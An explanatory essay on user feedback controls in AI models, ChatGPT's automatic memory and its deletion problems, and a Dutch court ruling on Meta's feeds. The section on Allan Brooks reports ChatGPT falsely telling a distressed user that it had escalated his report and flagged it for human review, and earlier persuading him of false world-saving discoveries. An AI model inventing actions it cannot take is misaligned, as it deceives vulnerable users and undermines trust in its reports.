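A privacy notice would probably not solve the problem. Participants found the prototype's notice clear, but some admitted they would be unlikely to read it in real life. It also did not change most participants' understanding of what eBay would do with their data. Many already expected a thumbs-down to include the answer and the exchange that led to it. Only two mentioned that it might include data they hadn't typed, such as their location or purchase history.

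A short label beside the button may work better. Many participants understood from the words "Give feedback" that they could add details, while some who saw only thumbs took them for a simple vote. Frik and colleagues recommend using such text to tell people how they will benefit, for example through more customized recommendations. That might well bring in more ratings, but promising customization would mislead people if their ratings only train a shared model. They also recommend explaining how the company will use the feedback, which a company needs to do if it tells people they will benefit.

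### What goes along with a thumb

The companies give much more detail on their help pages. OpenAI makes an exception to its training opt-out for conversations that people rate, and other companies do the same. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when someone presses thumbs up or down in Claude, the company stores the entire conversation and may use it for training. This includes people who have opted out, according to ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*, an analysis of Anthropic's consumer terms. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, makes a similar exception for people who have turned off "Keep activity", the setting that otherwise lets Google use their chats to improve its AI.

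| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes with a rating | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, but not raw content from connected services such as Google Drive | The conversation, uploaded files and content from connected apps |
| Can the company use it after an opt-out? | Yes, for training | Yes, for training | Yes, to improve its products and machine learning |
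| How long the company keeps it | Not given in OpenAI's article on training | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years, if reviewed |
| Can the person withdraw it? | No method given in the same article | No method given in Anthropic's articles on training and storage | Deleting the chat does not delete reviewed feedback |

Gemini users who have turned off the Keep activity setting may share more than they expect when they send feedback, because Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context. Someone who asks about a rash in the morning and rates a recipe in the evening could be sending Google both conversations. Google disconnects the feedback from the person's account before trained reviewers look at it.

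Anthropic removes deleted Claude conversations from its systems within 30 days but keeps the data that goes with a rating for 5 years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. If people who have allowed training change their minds, Anthropic will stop using their chats for future training, although it can't remove them from models it has already trained. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar way to withdraw a rated conversation. It separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects privacy but may make it harder to find and remove one person's rating.

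A rating makes little difference to the privacy of people who allow training, because the company may already use their chats. It makes far more difference to people who have opted out, who are also the most likely to object. Yet both groups see the same thumbs. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, o.auth worried that the buttons meant OpenAI was training on their chats. Another user correctly replied that the thumbs stay visible when training is off, but had to guess how OpenAI used the ratings.

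The effect of feedback is even harder to predict on workplace accounts, because Google and Anthropic have opposite rules. In Gemini Notebook, a Google tool for working with one's own documents, Google doesn't use people's content to train its main models directly unless they give feedback. A thumbs up or down there also sends the documents. But Google's *What happens when you send feedback* exempts work and school accounts, whose content Google won't train on or show to reviewers even after a rating. Anthropic makes no such exception for its business products, where a rating lets it train on conversations it otherwise wouldn't use. An employee who switches from Gemini Notebook to one of these products could therefore let Anthropic train on an employer's plans with a click that didn't permit training before.

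Two rating tools from the same company can differ just as much. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" and offers a scale from 1 to 3. Anthropic records only the number, not the conversation. A programmer who learns this might reasonably but wrongly assume that Anthropic doesn't record the conversation when someone uses Claude's thumbs either.

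Someone who read all of these pages could predict fairly well where their data might go, but not what their rating would do to the model. None of the policies explains how much a rating counts, or whether a thumbs-down on an accurate but overlong answer would make later models briefer or less accurate. The policies are written to answer questions about privacy, and a person who wants to improve the assistant learns little from them.

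### Regenerating an answer

The companies explain even less about the regenerate button. OpenAI's article on training gives thumbs as its example of feedback and doesn't mention regenerating. Anthropic's article names only thumbs, and Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* covers ratings and problem reports. If training is on, the companies may use the conversation, presumably including any answer the user replaced. Users can't tell from these pages whether a company treats that answer as a failure.

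People often press regenerate for reasons other than disliking the answer. Suppose that 100 people press it. Forty dislike the answer, 40 like it but want to see what else the assistant might suggest, and 20 lost their connection halfway through. A company that counted every press as a rejection would be wrong about 60 of them. Collecting more data wouldn't correct this, because every mistake would count against the answer. The mistakes would also be more common for some requests than others. People who ask for cat names will often want a second list even if the first was good, so the model could learn that its first ideas for names are bad.

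Typed complaints are easier to interpret than a click on regenerate, which comes with no words, but they are still noisy. The researchers who labelled Liu, Zhang and Choi's chat logs didn't always agree on whether a message was feedback. If a person rephrases a request, the new wording may show what was missing from the answer, or only that the first request was unclear and the model did nothing wrong. A company that trains on these messages has to decide which it was, and the user never learns what it decided.

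A company could reduce the guesswork by asking people why they regenerated an answer. After the second answer, it could offer choices such as "The first one was wrong", "I wanted more ideas" and "It didn't load". This would take an extra click, and many people would ignore it, but those who responded could at least state their reason.

### Choosing between two answers

The purpose of side-by-side comparisons is clearer than that of thumbs. In *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes the label that ChatGPT displayed: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." Google shows similar comparisons in AI Studio, its website for developers, and explains that the votes help it understand which outputs people find most helpful. People who read either message know that they are judging two answers for the company's benefit.

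But they may not be able to express what they think. The same forum user was sometimes shown two nearly identical answers, and at other times two that were both wrong. The second case matters because the preference-tuning formula given earlier depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) − r(B). If an answer with one error beats an answer with three, the recorded preference is the same as if an excellent answer had beaten a good one. The model can learn from this choice that the first answer was better, but not that both were wrong. A "both are bad" button would record that, but the company would then need a training method that uses more than pairs of winners and losers.

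In another forum post, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user who wanted to help OpenAI complained that narrow columns made long answers hard to read, and asked for room to add a sentence or two about their choice. Each of these posts is one user's complaint, and OpenAI may have changed the layout since. But if people find it tiring to read both answers, some will choose by length or by the first few lines, and their choices will train the model more on appearance than on content.

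### Why people rarely explain what went wrong

Many people would leave a comment box empty. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset drawn from 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, in which fewer than 4% of conversations contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". Liu, Zhang and Choi found feedback in nearly every late message in everyday conversations. Late messages exist only in longer conversations, so both results could be true if most people leave quickly and those who stay spend much of their time correcting the assistant.

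Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people to find out why feedback is so poor. Eleven had used assistants for complicated work such as coding or research, and five, including schoolteachers and retired people, mostly used them for simpler things. The researchers grouped what they found into four barriers.

The first barrier is a loss of common ground. Ten participants described the assistant drifting away from the original goal in long conversations. Many reacted by starting again or doing the task themselves, so the assistant never received a correction. The second barrier is verification. Assistants invent facts and references, and people often don't have time to check whether an answer is right or whether a correction worked. The third is communication. People may see that something is wrong but be unable to put it into words, and the assistant seldom asks. The fourth is that people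 give too little information. One participant admitted that "out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it", and most of the other experienced users described doing much the same.

Some of the inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback, and one pointed out that ChatGPT had never asked for any.

These interviews also weaken the earlier assumption that a typed correction is the most predictable kind of feedback. Its effect is still much easier to check than a thumb's, but several participants had corrected an assistant only for it to apologize and repeat the mistake. Others had asked for one change to their code and got several, some of which broke parts that had been working. People can foresee what a request like "add the notice period" will do because it is short and specific, but they have much less reason for confidence about a request made two hours into work on a program.

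Companies can also misread a lack of feedback. One participant accepted mediocre answers and fixed them by hand because that was quicker than asking again. In the logs, this looks the same as a satisfied customer leaving. Companies that measure satisfaction by whether people complain will therefore miss dissatisfaction among some of their most experienced users.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with six aids designed to lower the barriers. Twenty people completed tasks with it and with ordinary ChatGPT, and their feedback was more frequent and better with the aids. This suggests that the interface partly shapes people's feedback habits. It would be useful to know whether people also give better feedback when they can predict what it will do. The researchers cite earlier work on organizations, which found that people give detailed feedback only when they expect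 the benefit to be worth the effort. Some of the eBay customers doubted that anyone would read their feedback, which would give them little reason to write it carefully.

### Allan Brooks asks ChatGPT to report itself

People with a serious problem may not use the thumbs. In the eBay tests, participants who had to report something harmful often skipped the thumbs and looked for a "report" option in a menu. Some expected, or at least wanted, to report it to the chatbot itself. Allan Brooks did this in May 2025, and ChatGPT told him that his report had gone through.

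In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed Brooks's whole conversation with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission. The conversation ran to more than a million words. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realized that none of this was true, he wanted OpenAI to know so that it could protect other users.

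Brooks told ChatGPT that the matter needed to be reported to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT answered that it would escalate the conversation internally "right now". Brooks was sceptical and asked whether this was true. ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically set off an internal alert, and that it had also raised one manually. When he asked for the status of the report a few hours later, ChatGPT replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident.

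ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither start a human review nor see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Brooks asked, asked again, and checked later, as a careful person should when the effect of feedback is unclear. Each time he got a more detailed false answer, which made the report sound more real.

Adler mentions another user in distress who also believed that ChatGPT could pass on a message. This user, who died that April, had thought he was writing to OpenAI's executives through the chatbot.

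Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team directly, describing severe psychological effects and offering the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and manage its memories. Brooks objected that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team. He then received a general message about chatbots making mistakes, which encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any answer that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". He wrote a third time, with files of excerpts, and again got no sign that anyone had taken in the details.

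A thumbs-down was a poor substitute for what Brooks was trying to do, because it attaches to one answer and he was complaining about a pattern that had developed over weeks. It might have sent the conversation to OpenAI, but it wouldn't have told him whether anyone read it, and he had no reason to think it would protect the next person. OpenAI now lists support conversations among the material it may use to improve its models. If his training setting was on, his emails to support might have been used that way too, but that wouldn't mean a person at OpenAI had decided what to do about his case.

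Adler sympathizes with the support team, which gets an enormous number of messages and many of whose members aren't trained to help someone in a crisis. The chatbot's false promises are easier to fix. Adler suggests giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A chatbot could also point people to a reporting route that exists. Gemini has a "Report legal issue" option in the menu below each answer, though that wouldn't have suited Brooks's complaint. An honest answer from ChatGPT would have sent Brooks to the support team a few hours sooner, but he would still have needed someone there to read his report.

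## ChatGPT's memory, which learns without being asked

People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or write to a support team know they have sent the company something, but ChatGPT's memory doesn't require any such step. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI's personalization lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, said that if someone has talked to ChatGPT about training for a marathon, it should remember this and be able to help with it in other conversations. That person only wanted advice about running, but what they said may affect answers to questions they haven't thought of yet.

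### From a list of notes to a summary

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three stages in the development of ChatGPT's memory. The first was saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. During a conversation, ChatGPT could add a short note about the user to a list that the user could read. OpenAI says this system relied on strong cues, such as the user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes didn't update themselves, so in December the list could still describe the trip as upcoming.

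In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT use past chats as well as the list. A background process went through many conversations and worked out what might be useful later, without the user asking. OpenAI now calls this the first version of "dreaming". The process could have odd effects. In May 2025, according to Axios, the developer Simon Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to put it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT did, but it also added a sign for Half Moon Bay, a town in California. When Willison asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before.

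The third stage began in June 2026, when OpenAI started to replace the list with a more capable version of dreaming. The new system updates its stored memories as time passes. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, so that the user gets restaurant tips for their home town again. OpenAI offered it first to paying subscribers in the US. It could extend the system to free users because it had cut the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth.

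Out-of-date memories were a problem. When the Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, the picture included a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married. But automatic updating can also introduce errors when people don't do what they had planned. If someone cancelled the Singapore trip and never mentioned it, ChatGPT's memory could still be updated to show that they went.

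OpenAI says the new system recalls relevant facts better than earlier systems did. It tests this with questions that ChatGPT can answer well only by using something the user said before. It also tests whether ChatGPT follows people's preferences and takes account of the date. None of these tests directly measures how often ChatGPT uses a memory when it shouldn't, as it did with the sign.

### What users can see

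Users of the new system get a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and can type corrections to it. A panel called Sources may also appear below an answer, listing past chats, files or emails that helped to personalize it. According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary can leave out less relevant or unsuitable details, and Sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. Instagram's editable list of topics has the same limitation.

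A user can therefore be fairly sure that ChatGPT has any memory shown in the summary or the panel, but can't conclude that a memory missing from them is gone.

ChatGPT's answer sometimes shows what it has remembered. In one of OpenAI's examples, a traveller asks for help with a trip to Singapore. For the first night, ChatGPT recommends restaurants that take reservations rather than the city's open-air food halls, and explains that the traveller dislikes cramped seating. The traveller can reply that they would put up with a cramped seat for the noodles. If ChatGPT had left out the food halls without giving a reason, the traveller might never have known they had missed them.

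Some people preferred the list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" (a set of standing instructions) and calls the change "really disruptive". OpenAI still lets some users switch back to the list.

### Who wrote the old list

ChatGPT wrote most of even the old list on its own initiative. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 80 people, mainly in Europe and the US, who had obtained their data from OpenAI and donated it. Of the 80, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in total. To find out who had started each entry, the researchers searched the message just before it for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They found such a request before only 84 entries, so ChatGPT had written the other 96%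 without a detected request.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same result with more data from other countries. They had the histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with 7,051 memory updates from 766 of them. They searched for phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches to allow for typing errors and different spellings. By this test, 95.36% of the updates were automatic.

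Keyword searches can miss real requests to remember something and count sentences that aren't requests. A search for "remember" would miss "Keep in mind that I'm vegetarian," and a search for "store," another word that Dash and colleagues looked for, would count "Which store sells running shoes?" But even if both searches had missed half of the real requests, more than 90% of the entries would still have been automatic.

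OpenAI's help article did say in January 2026 that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. But few people read help articles, and when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the "memory updated" notification didn't appear in the chat every time ChatGPT saved something.

Most of the entries were at least accurate. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare them with everything the user had written. The model classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user and another 14% as following logically, which left 9% with weak support or none. In one of the weaker cases, a person asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the person could have been choosing music for a friend's party.

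An accurate note can still mislead if ChatGPT keeps using it after the situation has changed. In an example from Zaman and Hoque, with details altered for privacy, a user asked about symptoms and ChatGPT saved a note that the user had a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever. Someone who mentions a cough in February wouldn't expect ChatGPT to take it into account in May.

Both audits predate the new system of June 2026, with Zaman and Hoque's data ending in February, and both counted only saved memories. Background dreaming is designed to work without a request, so the share of automatic memories has presumably grown since the audits. This would now be hard to check because, according to Zaman and Hoque, individual entries are hidden by default and no longer seem to be included in the file that users can download.

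### What people think memory is

People can't predict what a remark will do if they misunderstand where it goes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. They asked how people thought an assistant's memory worked, with ChatGPT as the main example, and found four kinds of answer.

Some participants believed that memory lasted only as long as one conversation. When an assistant got stuck on a bad instruction, they would open a new chat to clear it. Others thought that what they typed became part of the model's training data, and one of them worried that this happened "from the very beginning". A third group imagined a system that picks out or summarizes important points, and one participant described it storing them in a separate memory. The rest said they didn't know. Even an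 AI researcher among the participants had never used the feature.

The third idea is closest to how ChatGPT works. Someone with the first idea might describe an illness in one chat and assume that ChatGPT would forget it once the window was closed. Someone with the second might withhold a harmless detail for fear that it would appear in strangers' answers. Both ideas are partly right, because ChatGPT has temporary chats that create no memories, and OpenAI may train on ordinary chats if the user allows it. With only 18 participants, the study can't show how common each belief is. But a label on a feedback button can correct a false belief, and there is no button to label when a user makes a passing remark.

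### "I'm training for a marathon"

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT in August for quick weekday dinners and adds, "I'm training for a marathon in November." The remark affects the answer right away, probably by adding more pasta and rice. She expects that and can say so if she doesn't want it.

Later, the background process may add the marathon to what ChatGPT remembers about her. In October she asks for a plan for a weekend in Lisbon with her sister. ChatGPT recommends a hotel near a riverside running path and plans a quiet Saturday evening. She can work out why if the Sources panel lists the August chat. Otherwise, she may think ChatGPT would recommend the same weekend to anyone.

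A week later she hurts her knee and withdraws from the race, but doesn't tell ChatGPT. After November, the memory might change to record that she ran it, just as the note about Singapore changed after July. When she asks about knee pain in January, ChatGPT could then answer as if she had recently run 42 kilometres.

In August, she could have answered very few of the five questions. She would have known that the remark would mostly affect her own answers, though perhaps not that it would influence the choice of her sister's hotel. If she has left the training setting on, OpenAI may also use her chats and remembered information to train its models, which could affect strangers. She could have guessed the direction of the remark's effect on answers about dinners, but not on those about hotels or knee pain. She could not have known how much the remark would matter or when, because ChatGPT looks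 for relevant memories only when they seem likely to improve an answer.

ChatGPT might also add its own guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 language models by giving them three facts about each of 150 invented people and asking for personalized writing, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. A separate model then checked each claim about the person against the three facts. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotypes or had no basis. The models invented least in concrete tasks, such as choosing a gift, and most in imaginative ones, such as describing the apartment.

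These figures overstate the problem for ordinary use, because nobody can describe an apartment from three facts without making things up. They are also much higher than the 9% of real ChatGPT entries with weak or no support. Still, a model could save its inventions and later treat them as facts. Sun and colleagues tested this in a small pilot in which models updated a profile over eight rounds of conversation. In nine of the 12 models, the number of inferred traits grew steadily, by roughly 5 to 15 a round, and the models that added the most hardly ever removed any. But the pilot used only two invented people and instructed the models to preserve earlier traits, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT's memory behaves this way.

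### Why deleting is hard

If the woman wants ChatGPT to forget the marathon, the most obvious option may be "Don't mention this again" in the memory summary. OpenAI explains that this makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the chat, file or email it came from. Someone who expects it to erase the information will be wrong about what ChatGPT still has.

Deleting the August chat may not be enough either, because ChatGPT may have stored the remark as a separate saved memory, which would remain. If she deletes only the saved memory, the remark is still in the chat. OpenAI therefore tells people to delete both, and to remove the information from the summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Switching memory off for a while wouldn't solve the problem, because her old chats would remain and ChatGPT could recreate the memory from them when she switched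 it back on.

To follow these instructions, she would have to remember every conversation that mentioned the marathon. ChatGPT may have mentioned it itself, for example in the Lisbon plan, which she has no reason to think of as a conversation about running.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows this problem in three assistants. A user told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget it, but ChatGPT brought the fact up in the next exchange. With Microsoft's Copilot, the user removed a fact from the saved memories and Copilot said it wouldn't keep it, but a later answer referred to the fact because it was still in the chat. Gemini lets people delete single messages, which is more precise, but after the user deleted every message that mentioned Paris, Gemini's other replies still revealed where the user lived.

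Ohrimenko's explanation is that a model writes each reply from a set of earlier messages, called its context, and any of these may leave traces in the reply. That reply can then be part of the context for another one. Deleting message m properly therefore means deleting everything in

Dep(m) = m itself + Dep(r) for every reply r that had m in its context.

The rule is recursive, so it follows the information from reply to reply. Suppose a user writes the odd-numbered messages in a conversation of eight and reveals a fact in message 1. Replies 2, 4 and 8 had message 1 in their context, while reply 6 had only message 5. To remove the fact, the system must delete messages 1, 2, 4 and 8, and it can keep the other four.

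Assistants don't usually keep contexts this separate. If each reply uses the one before it, as is common, the rule requires the system to delete everything after message 1. Summaries make the problem worse, because a summary drawn from hundreds of chats depends on all of them, and so does every answer that uses it. Removing a single fact gets harder as an assistant gets better at combining information about a person.

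Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that limits the damage. It gives the model at most five relevant earlier messages for each reply and records which ones it provided. When the user deletes something, DeLLM searches for matching messages and uses the record to delete every reply that had one of them in its context, even if the message didn't affect the reply. Ohrimenko reports that in tests with small models, DeLLM deleted most of what users asked it to and still answered questions well. But it can miss related messages. If the woman later wrote "my long run went badly", DeLLM would delete that only if its search recognized that it was about the marathon.

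### Claude and Gemini

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) compared how much personal information five assistants kept, showed and deleted. The researchers created two fictional people, each with 83 personal facts, such as an employer, an illness or a favourite food. They chose unusual details that the assistants were unlikely to guess. The fictional users mentioned the facts during ordinary tasks and never asked an assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but left memory on, checked what each memory page displayed, and asked the assistants directly about every fact. Finally, they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

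| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts kept after the chats were deleted, out of 83 | 67 | 26 | 28 |
| Facts visible on the memory page | 33 | 21 | 0 |
| Direct questions that brought out the fact, chats deleted | 35.0% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Direct questions that brought out the fact, chats and memory deleted | 26.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Claude came closest to showing people what it had kept. Gemini kept about as much as Claude but displayed none of it, though it revealed some facts when the researchers asked what it remembered. ChatGPT kept far more than either and showed people about half of it.

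ChatGPT also did much worse on deletion. After the researchers had deleted everything they could, it still revealed details such as ulcerative colitis and a newly approved work visa. Some of these details might have disappeared later, since OpenAI warns that deletion can take time and the researchers waited only two days. ChatGPT may also have guessed a few facts that have only a handful of possible values, such as marital status, but it is much less likely to have guessed ulcerative colitis.

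The tests took place in June and July 2026 on free accounts, while OpenAI was still rolling out the new system to free users, so some of the ChatGPT results may come from the older one. Two fictional people are also a small sample. But the differences between the companies are large, and they suggest that an AI system can have a memory without ChatGPT's problems with deletion. Those problems may be partly due to ChatGPT remembering more than Claude and Gemini, which had less to delete.

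### Answers with and without a memory

The most direct way to find out what a memory does is to ask the same question with and without it. OpenAI uses such comparisons to advertise its new memory system. In one, a diver asks what to buy for an underwater camera. ChatGPT gives a general shopping list without memory, but with memory it recommends a part that fits the diver's equipment.

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to test whether an assistant should store a memory at all. In its example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague's farewell dinner, and the assistant wrongly notes that the user is a strict vegetarian. Three weeks later the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant refuses to suggest beef.

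ConMem tries to catch such mistakes in advance by inventing three future questions for each memory. The memory should help with one and make no difference to another. It could mislead the model on the third, because something has changed, such as the person the question is about. A model answers each question twice, once with the memory and once without. One judge picks the better answer without knowing which one used the memory, and another checks whether the memory caused the difference.

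ConMem converts the results into points. On the question where the memory should help, a better answer earns 1 point and a harmful use of the memory loses 1. On the unrelated question, bringing up the memory needlessly loses half a point and a harmful use loses 1. On the trap, a helpful use earns half a point, a needless one loses half a point, and a harmful one loses 1.5. ConMem stores the memory if the total is above zero, rejects it if the total is below zero, and refers a tie to another judge.

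For the marathon, the three questions might be about a meal plan, a cover letter, and a weekend with the woman's father, who has a bad knee. Suppose the memory improves the meal plan (+1), adds a pointless line about stamina to the cover letter (−0.5), and leads ChatGPT to suggest that her father join a long run (−1.5). The total is −1, so ConMem would reject the memory. If ChatGPT had left the marathon out of the weekend plan, the total would have been +0.5, and ConMem would have stored the memory.

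Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested ConMem on 1,079 memories that real users had judged, using invented conversations as background. It agreed with the users 75.16% of the time. That is only slightly more than the 72.2% a system that stored everything would have scored, since the users wanted to keep 779 of the memories. ConMem's average accuracy across the memories to keep and those to reject was 64.15%, compared with 50% for storing everything, so it is clearly better than no filter but still makes many mistakes.

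The users wanted to keep nearly three-quarters of the memories, so although ChatGPT writes most memories without being asked, people wouldn't necessarily object to most of them. Even when they're glad ChatGPT remembered something, they may not have been able to predict that it would.

ChatGPT users can run a rough version of this test by asking a question in an ordinary chat, then again in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized", which doesn't use their memories for personalization. Because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway, they would need to repeat the question a few times in each. Even then, they would learn only the combined effect of all their memories and custom instructions. OpenAI could make the test much easier by adding a button that rewrites an answer without one chosen memory. With that button, the woman could have seen in October how ChatGPT's memory of the marathon was affecting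 its answers about her weekend in Lisbon.

### Better recall, less to check

Better recall makes ChatGPT more predictable in one way. People know their own lives, and they expect an assistant that remembers them to be up to date. A user who came home from Singapore in July would be more surprised if ChatGPT recommended a Singapore restaurant in December than if it recommended one nearby. On most days, the new system probably gives answers closer to what users expect.

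The old list was better when something went wrong. A user who got a strange answer could read the notes, find the false one and delete it. That already worked less well after April 2025, when ChatGPT began to use past chats that weren't on the list. Now the user starts from a summary that may not mention the false memory, and the memory may have changed since it affected the answer.

OpenAI could fix this without giving up the new system by keeping the summary for everyday reading and letting people open a full record with the date of each memory, the chat it came from and any later changes. Few people would read the whole record, but they would only need it after a strange answer. Until OpenAI offers something like this, users who want a list of separate notes have to go back to saved memories, if their account allows it, and update the notes themselves.

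## The Dutch ruling against Meta and the rights to know, choose and contest

On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram. Users could already switch deliberately from the feed Meta had picked for them, but Meta's feed returned the next time they opened the app. ChatGPT has the opposite fault, since it sometimes keeps remarks its users never asked it to remember.

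Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought the case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In April 2025 the group had complained to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, but such complaints take months. Then the Dutch government fell, and new elections were set for October 29. Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom said in an interview for *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) that the group went to court because it couldn't wait for the European Commission. The court ruled ten days after the hearing.

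### A choice that lasted until the app closed

Meta has offered chronological feeds since March 2022, but they were hard to find. According to an extract of the summons, Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), Instagram users on Android phones saw only the Instagram logo, with no sign that it hid other feeds. Facebook users had to look in a separate menu. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* reports that Facebook's short videos, called Reels, had no alternative feed.

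The court applied three articles of the DSA. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (predicting a person's interests from data about them). Article 27(3) requires platforms to let people select and change their preferred version directly and easily, in the part of the app where the ranking happens. Article 25 bans designs, often called dark patterns, that manipulate people or seriously impair their ability to choose freely.

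Meta argued about timing more than about these rules, and the court found that Meta had broken them. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's main reasoning. Choosing a chronological feed "requires an active action on the part of the user", whereas someone who moves to another part of the app hasn't decided to go back to profiling. The court held that the reset was a dark pattern because making people choose again every time they open the app leads to "choice fatigue".

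The court gave Meta two weeks to make a user's choice of feed last after they closed the app, and to put the switch where people could easily find it. It found the existing switch acceptable on some screens, such as Instagram's home page on iPhones. People who chose the chronological feed lost direct access to their messages and had to return to the profiled feed to read them. The court didn't decide whether this was lawful because, as DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) points out, Bits of Freedom hadn't asked for an order about it.

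A chronological feed is one of the most predictable controls a platform can offer, because switching to it affects only the person who switches, replaces the whole ranking at once, and is easy to reverse. The reset made it less predictable, because users couldn't have foreseen that checking their messages would undo their choice. The ruling lets people use a feed in which likes and angry replies matter much less, but it doesn't make the effects of those signals on the profiled feed any easier to predict.

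### Six months, or three

Meta told the court that any order should apply only until the elections, which were four weeks away, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to do anything. Meta also argued that the dispute belonged with the European Commission. A spokesperson told Smalley of The Record that Meta had already made substantial changes to comply with the DSA and that national courts shouldn't decide the matter.

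The last argument has some merit, since Meta could end up running a different version of Instagram in each of the EU's 27 countries. But the DSA allows private lawsuits alongside the Commission's own enforcement, and the Commission had not explained how platforms should comply with Article 27(3). The Dutch government also told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the court had interpreted existing EU rules rather than created a stricter Dutch rule.

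Meta asked for the orders to be suspended until January 31, 2026, and the appeal court suspended them until December 31, 2025. Meta introduced the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, half the minimum time it had said it needed. About 4% of users waited until at least mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs.

On appeal, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it still disagreed and planned to contest the finding in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided on March 10, therefore deals mostly with urgency and penalties. The court upheld both orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days, which the judges thought was too weak an incentive for a company of its size.

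Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In August 2026, after months of testing, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders. During the tests, Meta had often shown different users different versions of the same screen, so the group couldn't easily tell a bug from an experiment or a refusal to comply.

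### The explanation that Bits of Freedom didn't get

Bits of Freedom had also asked for better information. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria they use to recommend things, why some criteria matter more than others, and any options people have to influence them. The group argued that Meta listed only some of its signals, described them vaguely, placed the list several clicks away from its terms and conditions, and didn't say how much each signal mattered.

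It therefore asked the court to make Meta publish the relative importance of its ranking criteria, with reasons. It also asked for the word "Profiled" above every profiled feed and a pop-up telling people about the alternative. The court ruled that users could keep their choice of feed, but it refused all three of these requests in the fast-track proceedings.

Even full compliance with Article 27 would leave most of the five questions unanswered. A platform could write that it gives a lot of weight to comments because they show interest, and a user who read this might guess that an angry comment on a post will bring more posts like it. That covers the direction and, very roughly, the size of the effect, but not how soon it comes or how long it lasts. A platform also has to mention a button like "Not interested" if it influences the main criteria, but it doesn't have to publish how well the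 button works. X's published weights give much more detail than Article 27 requires, and its users still can't predict how far one reply will change their feed.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

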